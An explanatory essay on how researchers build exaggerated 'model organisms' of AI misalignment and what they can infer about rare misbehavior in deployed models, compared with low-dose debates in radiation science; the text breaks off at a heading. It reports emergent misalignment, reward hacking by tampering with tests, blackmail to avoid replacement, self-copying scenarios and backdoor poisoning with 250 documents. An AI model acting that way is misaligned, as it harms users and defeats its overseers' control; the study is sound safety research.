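# Inferring rare, subtle AI misbehavior from exaggerated misalignment demonstrations

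## What a misalignment demonstration is, and how it is exaggerated

A language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions or its users' interests, such as by giving dangerous advice or lying about its own work. In publicly used models, such behavior is often rare or slight, which makes it hard to study, so researchers build models that misbehave often and openly. They look for causes in these models, test detection tools on them, and draw conclusions about the models in public use. A strong case is a model that misbehaves frequently or blatantly, a weak case is one that misbehaves rarely or slightly, and the target model is the deployed or soon-to-be-deployed model that the conclusion is about. How well such a conclusion applies to the target model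 depends partly on how researchers produced the strong case.

### From a prompt to a rate of bad answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, the usual choice in the experiments below, the draw follows the computed probabilities exactly. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce ninety-nine harmless answers and then a harmful one.

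It follows that "does the model misbehave on this prompt?" has a probability for an answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define it as follows. Take a prompt x and a behavior B, and write B(o) = 1 when an answer o shows the behavior. The elicitation probability of x is then

p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], where o is one answer sampled from the model's possible answers to x.

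The direct way to estimate a prompt's elicitation probability is to sample many answers and count how many show the behavior. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, below 0.01, including some prompts that the model almost always refuses. The "misalignment rate" in a typical experiment is the average elicitation probability over a list of prompts, so it depends on the list as well as the model. For example, eight questions at 5% each produce the same rate as one question at 40% and seven at zero.

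The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant and to decline harmful requests (safety training). Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training on a small set of examples, each consisting of a prompt and an answer. It shifts the weights so that answers like those become more probable. Changing every weight takes a lot of computation, so many experimenters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights W with, say, 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. B has 5,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,000 columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The adapter holds 320,000 numbers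 at rank 32 and 10,000 at rank 1, compared with 25 million in W.

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next, change with every prompt. Researchers can also steer a model without training it, by adding a chosen direction to these activations to make a behavior more or less likely.

Another language model, known as a judge, then nearly always grades the answers, which number in the hundreds of thousands in the larger studies. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a convention that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also follow in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the count. Some researchers replace the single score with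 an average of all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge that assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40 yields 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34.

Such details affect the measured misalignment rate more than they should. If the experimenter counts a score of exactly 30 as misaligned, the answer in that example is misaligned if graded by its most likely score but acceptable if graded by its average. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same set of answers with different judges and different rules for scores on the boundary, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two papers can therefore report rates that differ by a factor of three even if their models are the same.

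### Model organisms

The name for these deliberately misbehaving models, "model organisms", comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the mouse or the fruit fly, that biologists study in depth to learn about other species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes several proposed justifications for generalizing from one species to another, including shared ancestry. It also notes that medical researchers often pick an animal as a stand-in for a human disease because it shows similar symptoms, even where the cause of the disorder is unknown. The usage in AI is closest to that last practice. An AI model organism is a model that researchers deliberately built or altered to show a chosen misbehavior so they could study it, which makes it more like a mouse bred to grow tumors than like the mouse as a species.

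Exaggeration was part of this research from the beginning. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Anthropic, recommends starting with "maximal spoonfeeding", which means explicitly training or prompting the model to do the bad thing, and then gradually withdrawing the help. On the proposal's scale of realism, the lowest level is a model that can do the bad thing when someone trains it to, which proves only that the behavior is possible. At higher levels, the behavior appears in a training setup that favors it, then in ordinary training, and finally in training that developers designed to prevent it. The researchers hoped to judge how far off a failure was by how much artificial help it took to produce.

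Researchers have since applied the label to quite different projects, which *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) sorts by purpose. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible for some safety technique. For example, a password-locked model shows a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and researchers test whether their methods can bring out the skill without it. Natural organisms come from a plausible change to an ordinary training process and show how that process could go wrong. One example is a model with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Constructed organisms are attempts to build the feared system directly. For example, researchers might train a model on an explicit objective to scheme, which nobody would do for a product, to learn how a real schemer would behave.

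Readers of Ward's post objected that the worst-case and constructed kinds overlap, since researchers optimize directly for the unwanted property in both. The reply was that the two kinds must meet different standards: a worst-case organism should be harder to deal with than real misalignment but need not resemble it, while a constructed organism only has to resemble it. This separates uses of a model rather than kinds of model, because one scheming model could serve in either role, and the standard depends on what a researcher concludes from it. Another commenter distrusted the worst-case idea altogether, arguing that an organism can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one does not.

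### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is the most closely examined of these demonstrations. Jan Betley and colleagues, who first reported it in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant returns code with a security hole. The user did not ask for insecure code and gets no warning. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some of those answers suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

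Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user openly ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Models trained on either set stayed well behaved on the standard questions, and Betley and colleagues suggested that the harm lies in what the insecure answers imply about the assistant's intentions. But the teaching dataset can still produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the newer GPT-4.1 on it and got misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

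The 20% comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues selected these after the fact because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions that Betley's team had preregistered, the rate was 6%. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on odd but harmless data. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences led to misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers, and training on scatological material did so in 4.52%. The model and grading differ from Betley's, so these results don't explain away the 6%, but they do make a rate of that size weak evidence for an effect specific to insecure code.

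Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Misalignment rose on all six of their tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on deception. The effect was less consistent in other models. They trained twelve open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) twice each, and compared versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions.

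Researchers who want to study the internal workings of such a model need an open one that misbehaves more often than this. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) set out to build one in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They started from the open model Qwen-Coder-32B, whose insecure-code version gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time, a sign that this kind of training can damage a model. They replaced the code with bad advice in plain English on medicine, extreme sports or personal finance, again in reply to innocent requests. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on these sets gave misaligned answers 18 to 39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent. The same method also misaligned a model with half a billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained through a single rank-1 adapter, where the rates ranged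 from 9.5% for sports to 21.5% for finance. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that reckless medical advice misaligned all twelve models they tried it on.

A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues argued that the higher rates of misbehavior partly reflect an easier test, because the models were trained on bad advice and then asked for advice, which requires much less generalization than going from code to advice. Turner and colleagues answered that a model has still generalized a long way if it learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then proposes a pyramid scheme or murdering one's husband. Both points can be true. The new organisms do misbehave broadly, and they do so more often partly because their training data is more similar to the questions.

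### Ways to make a case strong

Much of the exaggeration is in the training data. Every example in the insecure-code set is bad, whereas in real training, as Dubiński and colleagues note, good data would dilute any bad examples. Individual examples can also be more extreme. Turner and colleagues made a second version of their medical data in which the assistant tells the user to eat a rusty nail, instead of wrongly recommending iron supplements as in the milder version. The more extreme advice produced significantly more misalignment on unrelated questions.

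Researchers can also remove what normally holds the behavior back. A "helpful-only" model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Jones and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write prompts meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemicals, a task an ordinary assistant should refuse.

Steering acts on the model's activations rather than on the data. The experimenter finds a direction in the activations that is associated with the unwanted behavior, multiplies it by a number, and adds it to the activations while the model is answering. A larger number pushes the model harder toward that behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which a single steering vector was enough to cause broad misalignment.

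An experimenter can also leave the model unchanged and construct a situation that invites misbehavior. The Anthropic proposal describes a test for treacherous turns, meaning good behavior in training followed by bad behavior in use. The prompt gives the model a hostile goal, labels indicate whether it is in training or deployment, and the model reasons in a scratchpad that the grader never sees. The well-known scenarios in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced are also constructed situations. Such situations give the model both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, a combination it may seldom encounter in ordinary use.

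The choice of evaluation questions also exaggerates misalignment, even after the model is trained. Betley et al. gave two sets of questions to the same fine-tuned GPT-4o, and the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the set of eight and 6% on the set of 48.

### Four ways to be weak

"Weak" covers at least four different things, and a model can be weak in one of them without being weak in the others.

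Misbehavior can be rare per answer. The model is unlikely to misbehave on any given prompt, so a tester has to sample many answers to see it happen once.

Misaligned behavior can be confined to a few contexts, so that most prompts never elicit it and some often do. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user felt bored on a fishing trip. The context can also be a topic that the test leaves out. The insecure-code models averaged 0.00 on the eight standard questions, but Domingues and colleagues measured a shift of 0.18 on questions about discrimination. Their scale is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it, so a model that started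 at 50% would end at 59%.

Misbehavior can be only mildly harmful, such as recommending the wrong vitamin. The usual scoring misses nearly all of this because it counts an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30. A model whose answers all scored 45 would have a misalignment rate of zero.

Finally, misbehavior can be hard to recognize. A program with a security hole runs like any other, so a user who cannot read code has no reason to suspect it. Judges can also miss subtle cases, which Domingues and colleagues list among the limits of their method. Misbehavior that is hard to notice can still do serious harm, as a well-hidden hole in a bank's software could.

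One model from Dubiński and colleagues shows how much the rate of misaligned answers can depend on the format of the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it the standard questions. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. The model is a weak demonstration of misalignment on ordinary questions, but in a coding format it is a stronger one than Betley's original, with answers just as bad. If one prompt in a hundred used such a format, those prompts alone would add 0.25 percentage points to the model's overall rate, as much misbehavior as from a model that misbehaved once in 400 answers whatever the prompt. More sampling on ordinary questions would eventually expose that second model, but a tester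 would have to think of asking for a Python string to discover the 25% rate in the first.

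## The inference laid out, and the conclusions it might support

Suppose a company is about to release a model and wants to know how often it will give misaligned answers. Its testers have sampled a few hundred answers and found nothing wrong. They know about the insecure-code experiment, in which 6,000 bad examples produced misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, and they suspect that some bad examples slipped into their own training data. To turn the experimental result into a figure for their own model, they need an argument with five premises:

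1. A strong dose of some cause produced the misbehavior at a measured rate.
2. The target model received a smaller dose of the same cause.
3. The company knows the shape of the dose-response curve between the two doses.
4. The same mechanism produces the misbehavior at both doses.
5. The figure for the target model refers to the same thing that the researchers measured in the strong case.

The dose is how much of the cause a model receives, such as the number of bad training examples, and the dose-response curve gives the rate of misbehavior at each dose. If all five premises are true, the company can read its model's rate of misbehavior off the curve.

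Experiments can establish premise 1 directly, but only for the questions and judge they used. Gupta and colleagues call this behavioral evidence, which shows that a behavior occurs at a certain rate in a given setting under a given evaluator. They distinguish it from functional evidence, which shows that the behavior reliably causes some harm, and from causal-mechanistic evidence, which shows why the behavior happens. This last kind requires researchers to intervene on the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. Premise 4 is a causal-mechanistic claim, so even a high misalignment rate can't support it alone.

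In the simplest version of premise 3, harm is proportional to dose, so a hundredth of the dose does a hundredth of the harm. The calculations below assume this because it keeps the arithmetic easy, but only experiments at several doses can show whether it is right.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook. Most published rates come from answers to short questions, while the target model may mostly operate a computer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that reads a one-page scenario in which its developers will soon retire its weights and it could copy itself, and then answers whether it would. An agent in that position would find the news in one email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to work out for itself that it could copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that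 the evidence on whether answers predict actions is still preliminary. Until there is more evidence, a 20% rate of alarming answers could accompany a higher or a lower rate of harmful acts.

### What counts as a dose

Premise 2 assumes that the strong case and the target model can be placed on the same scale. Radiation dose has a physical unit, but language-model training has no equivalent. Researchers have varied at least five quantities that could serve as a measure of dose, and these quantities don't agree with one another.

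The most intuitive difference between the demonstrations and real training is the share of bad data. Betley's insecure-code set was 100% bad, while a real dataset might be 1% bad or less. When Dubiński and colleagues varied the share, average misalignment across all their questions rose with it, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared abruptly.

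Counting bad examples can give a very different answer from measuring their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 bad documents in the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a type of hidden response called a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number also mattered more than the share when the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

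A backdoor may be a special case. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response, whereas training on good advice directly counteracts training on bad advice. Even so, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Measuring the dose by count instead of share can raise the predicted rate of misaligned answers a hundredfold for the company in the example, if it fine-tuned its model on 600,000 examples, 600 of them bad. By share, the model received a thousandth of the dose in the insecure-code experiment (0.1% against 100%), and the predicted rate on the straight line is 0.02%. By count, it received a tenth of the dose (600 against 6,000), and the predicted rate is 2%.

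Both scales also wrongly treat bad examples as interchangeable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that which ones do so depends on the model. An experimenter can't correct for this by rating how harmful each example looks. In the experiments of *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), bad medical advice misaligned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than insecure code or extreme sports advice did, even though the sports advice was the most openly harmful of the three. In Turner's experiments, more extreme medical advice caused more misalignment than milder medical advice, so explicitness may predict the effect within one topic but not across topics.

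Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers removed a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Even when the amount of bad data is fixed, the mix of domains it comes from affects the misalignment rate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, held the total constant and varied the number of domains. The average misalignment rate was 15.4% for a single domain and 26.9% for a mixture of four. That gap could be due to chance, but one pair of domains, code and finance, reached 41.0%.

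Training steps are a third candidate. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning on insecure code. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the version trained on insecure code stayed about as aligned as the version trained on secure code until step 8 of 40, by which point it had learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then fell sharply. But steps vary in size, because the experimenter also sets the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its original value, about three-quarters of the misalignment disappeared and nearly all of the task performance remained.

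Steering strength is the closest thing to a drug dose, since the experimenter sets it exactly. Nadaf extracted a set of directions associated with reckless personas from an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model and added them to its activations at increasing strength. The model gave misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, while random directions of the same size had no effect. But nobody steers the target model this way, so to place it on the scale, a researcher would have to measure how far its ordinary training had moved its activations in those directions. That measurement would probably miss something, because when Nadaf removed the directions from the activations of a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment went away. The internal dose may also take more than one number to describe. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*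 (2025), researchers steered a model with different internal features, including one they labeled "toxic persona", and got different sets of misbehaviors.

Finally, an experimenter can average the weights of an ordinary model and a misaligned one, say in the proportion 90 to 10, and treat the misaligned model's share as the dose. This produces any number of intermediate models without further training, but their behavior need not fall between that of the two originals. *BUMP* (2026) matched up the neurons of two small image classifiers and moved a short distance from one toward the other, and accuracy rose above that of the starting network. The effects of combined adapters also need not add up. Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on bad data from one domain, and the combination raised the probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four did individually.

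### The dose in a model with no known bad data

The dose is probably above zero for any large model. The company in the example at least suspects that it has bad examples, while most developers would say that they put none in. But web text contains bad medical advice, insecure code and many stories about hostile machines, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that such discussion of AI in the training text can itself make a model more or less aligned. Training by trial and error can also add to the dose unnoticed, if the model earns rewards for exploiting flaws in its tests.

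Even a dose of zero might have some effect, as the misalignment from Gupta's odd but harmless data suggests. But Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift in models trained on good answers to the same prompts as their bad datasets. Safety training then pushes in the opposite direction, so what matters may be the net dose, and no one has a unit for that either.

The most promising approach is to weight each training example by its estimated influence on the model. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, existing methods for tracing behavior back to training data can find the most damaging examples and estimate their relative influence. A developer could use these methods to compare its own data with the data in a strong case. An outside evaluator usually has no access to the training data and so can only guess whether premise 2 holds.

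### What each conclusion needs

A predicted rate is the most demanding of the conclusions that people draw from strong cases. *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, a philosophical paper about biology, holds that an inference from an organism is justified to the extent that the organism accurately represents its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which researchers have to justify each inference for the specific properties involved and can't rely on the organism's general track record. Applied to language models, this means that the same strong case can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

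| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| The behavior is possible | 1 |
| Ordinary training could produce it | 1 and 4, and rough versions of 2 and 3: ordinary training supplies the cause, and supplies enough of it |
| A remedy or detector that works on the strong case works on the weak one | 1, 4 and 5 |
| One model is worse than another | 1 for both models, 4 and 5, and rough versions of 2 and 3: the models received similar doses, and their curves don't cross |
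| The rate is about so much | All five, with numbers for 2 and 3 |

One clear example proves that a behavior is possible, but that can be a very weak conclusion. To check its multiple-choice test of misalignment, *Alignment Pretraining* gave the test to GPT-5.2 under two sets of instructions. The model picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. This confirms that GPT-5.2 can recognize the misaligned option, which was the purpose of the check, but it is no reason to expect the model to choose that option for itself.

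The best evidence that ordinary training could produce misalignment comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Sometimes the model learns to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model in coding environments from the company's real training process. When the model learned to hack them, it also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They got reward hacking consistently, but misalignment only in some models and some runs.

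Real training environments make premise 2 much easier to defend, because the dose in the experiment is close to the dose in an ordinary product. The two aren't identical, because the Anthropic team also fine-tuned its model on synthetic documents, according to the summary of earlier work in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. That post describes an attempt with reinforcement learning alone, in which the model showed no misaligned behavior on the post's tests. But the model also rarely succeeded at reward hacking, so the result doesn't show whether reward hacking is harmless without the extra documents or whether this model did too little of it.

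For testing remedies and detectors, how exaggerated a model's misalignment is matters less than whether the model responds to them as a subtly misaligned one would. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about animals that stand in for human patients: they have to react to an intervention as the patient would, but may differ in other ways. A method that removes misalignment from a strong case should work on a weak one if the same internal process causes both. The way researchers build the strong case can undermine this inference. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, investigate whether the usual construction methods make hidden behaviors unrealistically easy to find.

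The evidence on rankings is mixed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each and scored the 104 resulting models on two measures. One was the rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, and the other was the average shift across eight separately measured behaviors, such as deception and discrimination. The two measures ranked the eight original models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88, but they ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. For example, training on incorrect financial advice produced a slightly higher rate of misaligned answers than training on sycophantic answers (0.18 against 0.17), but less than half the average shift.

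In the same study, 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. These differences were largest at low and moderate rates and shrank near the highest rates, perhaps because a model that misbehaves in every way has little room to differ from another. A researcher who studied only models with high rates would therefore conclude that a single rate describes a model quite well, and would be wrong about models with lower rates, which most resemble those in public use.

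### The 2023 case for building them

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the original argument for this kind of research in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from Anthropic. No one had observed the failures they worried about most, in which a model deceives the people training it, and researchers were choosing between safety methods on the basis of philosophical arguments. Waiting for a natural example might not help, since a model that was good at deception would evade the tests. They proposed that researchers start by building deceptive models themselves, so that they would know the deception was there.

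The researchers planned to go beyond showing that deception was possible and draw what they called a phase diagram, a map of how the chance of misalignment depends on features of training, such as how often the trainers rewarded the wrong behavior or how much the model knew about its own situation. This is a dose-response curve with several doses. They expected to learn something whether misaligned models were hard or easy to build. Difficulty would suggest that alignment was easier than expected, while ease would mean that problems were probably more common than expected and would give researchers plenty of examples to study. It would have been especially reassuring if standard training removed the deception from every model built to behave well in training and turn hostile afterward, because such treachery would then be unlikely to arise in practice. The proposal adds that this was not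 the likely outcome, and that the team already had some evidence against it.

The proposal also raises the objection behind premise 4, that artificial misalignment might work differently from real misalignment, and responds by suggesting that researchers produce the same behavior in several ways. For instance, they could first produce a behavior with a prompt, then train it into the weights so that it appears without the prompt, and check whether the same remedies still work.

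A commenter on *Three types of model organism* raised a more basic objection, that a model organism can never prove that a failure is absent. Ward replied that researchers need a good reason to believe an artificial case is harder than the real one, not just a hope, and that if they have one, a safety method that handles the artificial case should also handle the real one. The commenter is right about proof, since no number of failed attempts to build a deceptive model can prove that ordinary training will never produce one. But the 2023 proposal treats failed attempts only as evidence, and one can calculate how much evidence they provide.

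### How far one demonstration should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that ordinary training gives the target model some bad tendency, and let S be a successful demonstration in a strong case. Then

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose a researcher starts out 10% confident in H. In one experiment, the team trains a model directly on the bad behavior. This nearly always works, with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.90 if it is false. After a success, the researcher's confidence should be

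0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905, or about 10.5%.

In another experiment, the team makes a small, realistic change to ordinary training. This succeeds with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, so a success raises the researcher's confidence in H to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40%. This experiment was less likely to succeed whether or not H is true, but its success is much stronger evidence for H because it would have been unlikely if H were false.

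Ward suggests that a behavior is more credible if it appears in model organisms that researchers built in several independent ways. But ten independent successes of the heavy-handed experiment would raise the probability only from 10% to about 16%. Independent constructions together provide strong evidence only if each could easily have failed.

Failure lowers the researcher's confidence in both experiments, from 10% to about 5.3% if direct training doesn't produce the behavior, and to about 4.7% if the gentle change doesn't. Three independent failures of the gentle change would lower it to just below 1%.

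How hard the researchers had to push, including the attempts that failed, is therefore part of the evidence, and a report that leaves it out is hard to interpret. If a team tries ten gentle changes and reports only that one succeeded, the chance of having a success to report when H is false rises from 10% to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reader who knows about the ten attempts but not how many worked should put the probability of H at about 15%, not 40%.

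The probabilities in these examples are invented. In practice, the hardest one to estimate is the chance of success when H is false. Control experiments, such as fine-tuning on odd but harmless data, are the best way to estimate it.

Experiments that fail to produce misalignment can also be useful. Most of the open models that researchers have fine-tuned only on insecure code stayed aligned on general questions. If adding insecure code never reduces misalignment, a model that stays aligned after training only on such code should also stay aligned after training on an ordinary dataset that contains a little of it. This inference doesn't require knowing exactly how misalignment varies with the amount of insecure code. However, it covers only the behaviors that the questions can detect, and Betley's eight questions missed the insecure-code models' shift toward discrimination.

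## The dispute over low doses in toxicology and radiation science

Toxicologists and radiation scientists have disagreed for decades about the shape of the curve between a strong dose and a weak one, which is premise 3 of the company's argument. They measure harm at high doses, where they can detect it, but most of the people they want to protect receive far lower doses. A typical animal test of a chemical puts about 50 animals in each dose group. If the chemical gave tumors to one animal in a hundred, about 60% of these groups would have no tumors (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Testers therefore raise the dose until tumors are common, sometimes far beyond what any person would consume, as when saccharin caused bladder tumors in rats. Scientists don't deliberately irradiate people to study cancer, so the human evidence comes from people exposed through war, medical treatment or work, and it is clearest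 where the doses were large.

Radiation doses are measured in grays (Gy), the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, or in sieverts (Sv), which also account for how damaging the type of radiation is. For X-rays and gamma rays the two are numerically equal. *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) gives some everyday doses in millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert): 0.1 for a return flight between New York and London, 3 for a year of natural background radiation, and 25 to the stomach of a child having an abdominal CT scan.

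### Four curves

Let E(d) be the excess risk at dose d, meaning the probability of cancer at that dose minus the probability at dose zero.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is E(d) = βd, the same proportional relationship as in the company's calculations. Its graph is a straight line through the origin, so any dose above zero adds risk.

In the threshold model, E(d) is zero up to some dose T and rises linearly above it, as β(d − T).

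Hormesis means that a small dose protects, so the curve dips below zero before it rises. One formula with this shape is E(d) = βd − γd·e^(−d/k), with γ larger than β. The second term is a benefit that outweighs the harm at doses well below k and fades at doses above it.

A supralinear curve is steepest near zero, so each unit of dose does more harm at low doses than at high ones. An example is E(d) = βd + s(1 − e^(−d/k)). Brenner and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which 0.25% of women are so sensitive to radiation that a small dose gives all of them breast cancer. The curve for the whole population would rise quickly until every sensitive woman had the disease, then rise more slowly as the dose increased the risk for everyone else. No one has found a group that is both that common and that sensitive.

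Radiation scientists also fit a linear-quadratic curve, αd + βd², which gets steeper as the dose grows. At low doses the squared term is negligible, so the curve is nearly straight, with a lower slope than a line fitted to the high-dose data.

The table gives the excess risk, in percentage points, for a made-up version of each of the four main curves. All four use a slope of 5 percentage points per sievert. *A better model?* (Augustine, 2025), an opinion piece in *Nuclear News*, takes this figure for fatal cancer from the US National Academies. The threshold is 50 mSv. The hormetic curve has γ = 10 points per sievert and k = 50 mSv, and the supralinear curve has s = 0.25 points and k = 5 mSv.

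| Curve | 1,000 mSv | 100 mSv | 10 mSv | 1 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNT | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Threshold | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hormesis | 5.00 | 0.36 | −0.032 | −0.005 |
| Supralinear | 5.25 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.050 |

At 1,000 mSv the highest and lowest predictions are about 10% apart. At 1 mSv the supralinear curve predicts ten times as much harm as LNT, the threshold curve predicts none, and the hormetic curve predicts a slight benefit.

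### How many people it takes to see a small effect

The obvious remedy is to study people who received low doses, but the number needed grows very quickly as the dose falls. Suppose a study compares N people who received dose d with N who did not, and a fraction p of the unexposed group dies of cancer. Chance alone makes the difference between the two groups vary with a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/N). To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If the true difference is βd, then

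N ≈ 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/(βd)².

The dose is squared in the denominator, so a study at a tenth of the dose needs a hundred times as many people. Cancer causes about one death in five, so p is 0.2. With the same slope of 5 percentage points per sievert, a study needs about 1,000 people in each group at 1,000 mSv, 100,000 at 100 mSv, and 10 million at 10 mSv, all followed until they die. Brenner and colleagues, crediting Pochin (1976) and Land (1980), similarly illustrate that if 500 people are enough at 1,000 mSv, 50,000 are needed at 100 mSv and about 5 million at 10 mSv.

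Researchers also can't easily pick the right curve from high-dose data. In the table, the threshold and supralinear curves differ by half a percentage point at 1,000 mSv. By the same reasoning, telling them apart at that dose would take more than 100,000 people who received it and as many who did not. The main study of atomic bomb survivors includes 2,060 people with known doses of 1 Gy or more.

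A bigger study also doesn't reduce bias. On the assumptions above, 10 mSv raises lifetime cancer deaths from 20% to 20.05%, and a trivial difference in smoking between the two groups could produce or hide a gap that small. *Epidemiology Without Biology*, a paper by opponents of LNT, quotes the epidemiologist John Boice making this point. Boice, then president of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, held that uncontrolled differences and statistical noise together make convincing evidence at low doses impossible.

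Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a disease that is rare without the dose in people who are unusually sensitive to it, because N also depends on p. Childhood cancer after X-rays in the womb meets both conditions. Brenner and colleagues cite a review of many such studies, which concluded that 10 mSv to the fetus causes a measurable increase in childhood cancer. For British examinations from 1958 to 1961, which gave an estimated mean dose of 6 mSv, the odds of dying of childhood cancer were 1.23 times as high as without the X-rays (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.48).

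### The atomic bomb survivors

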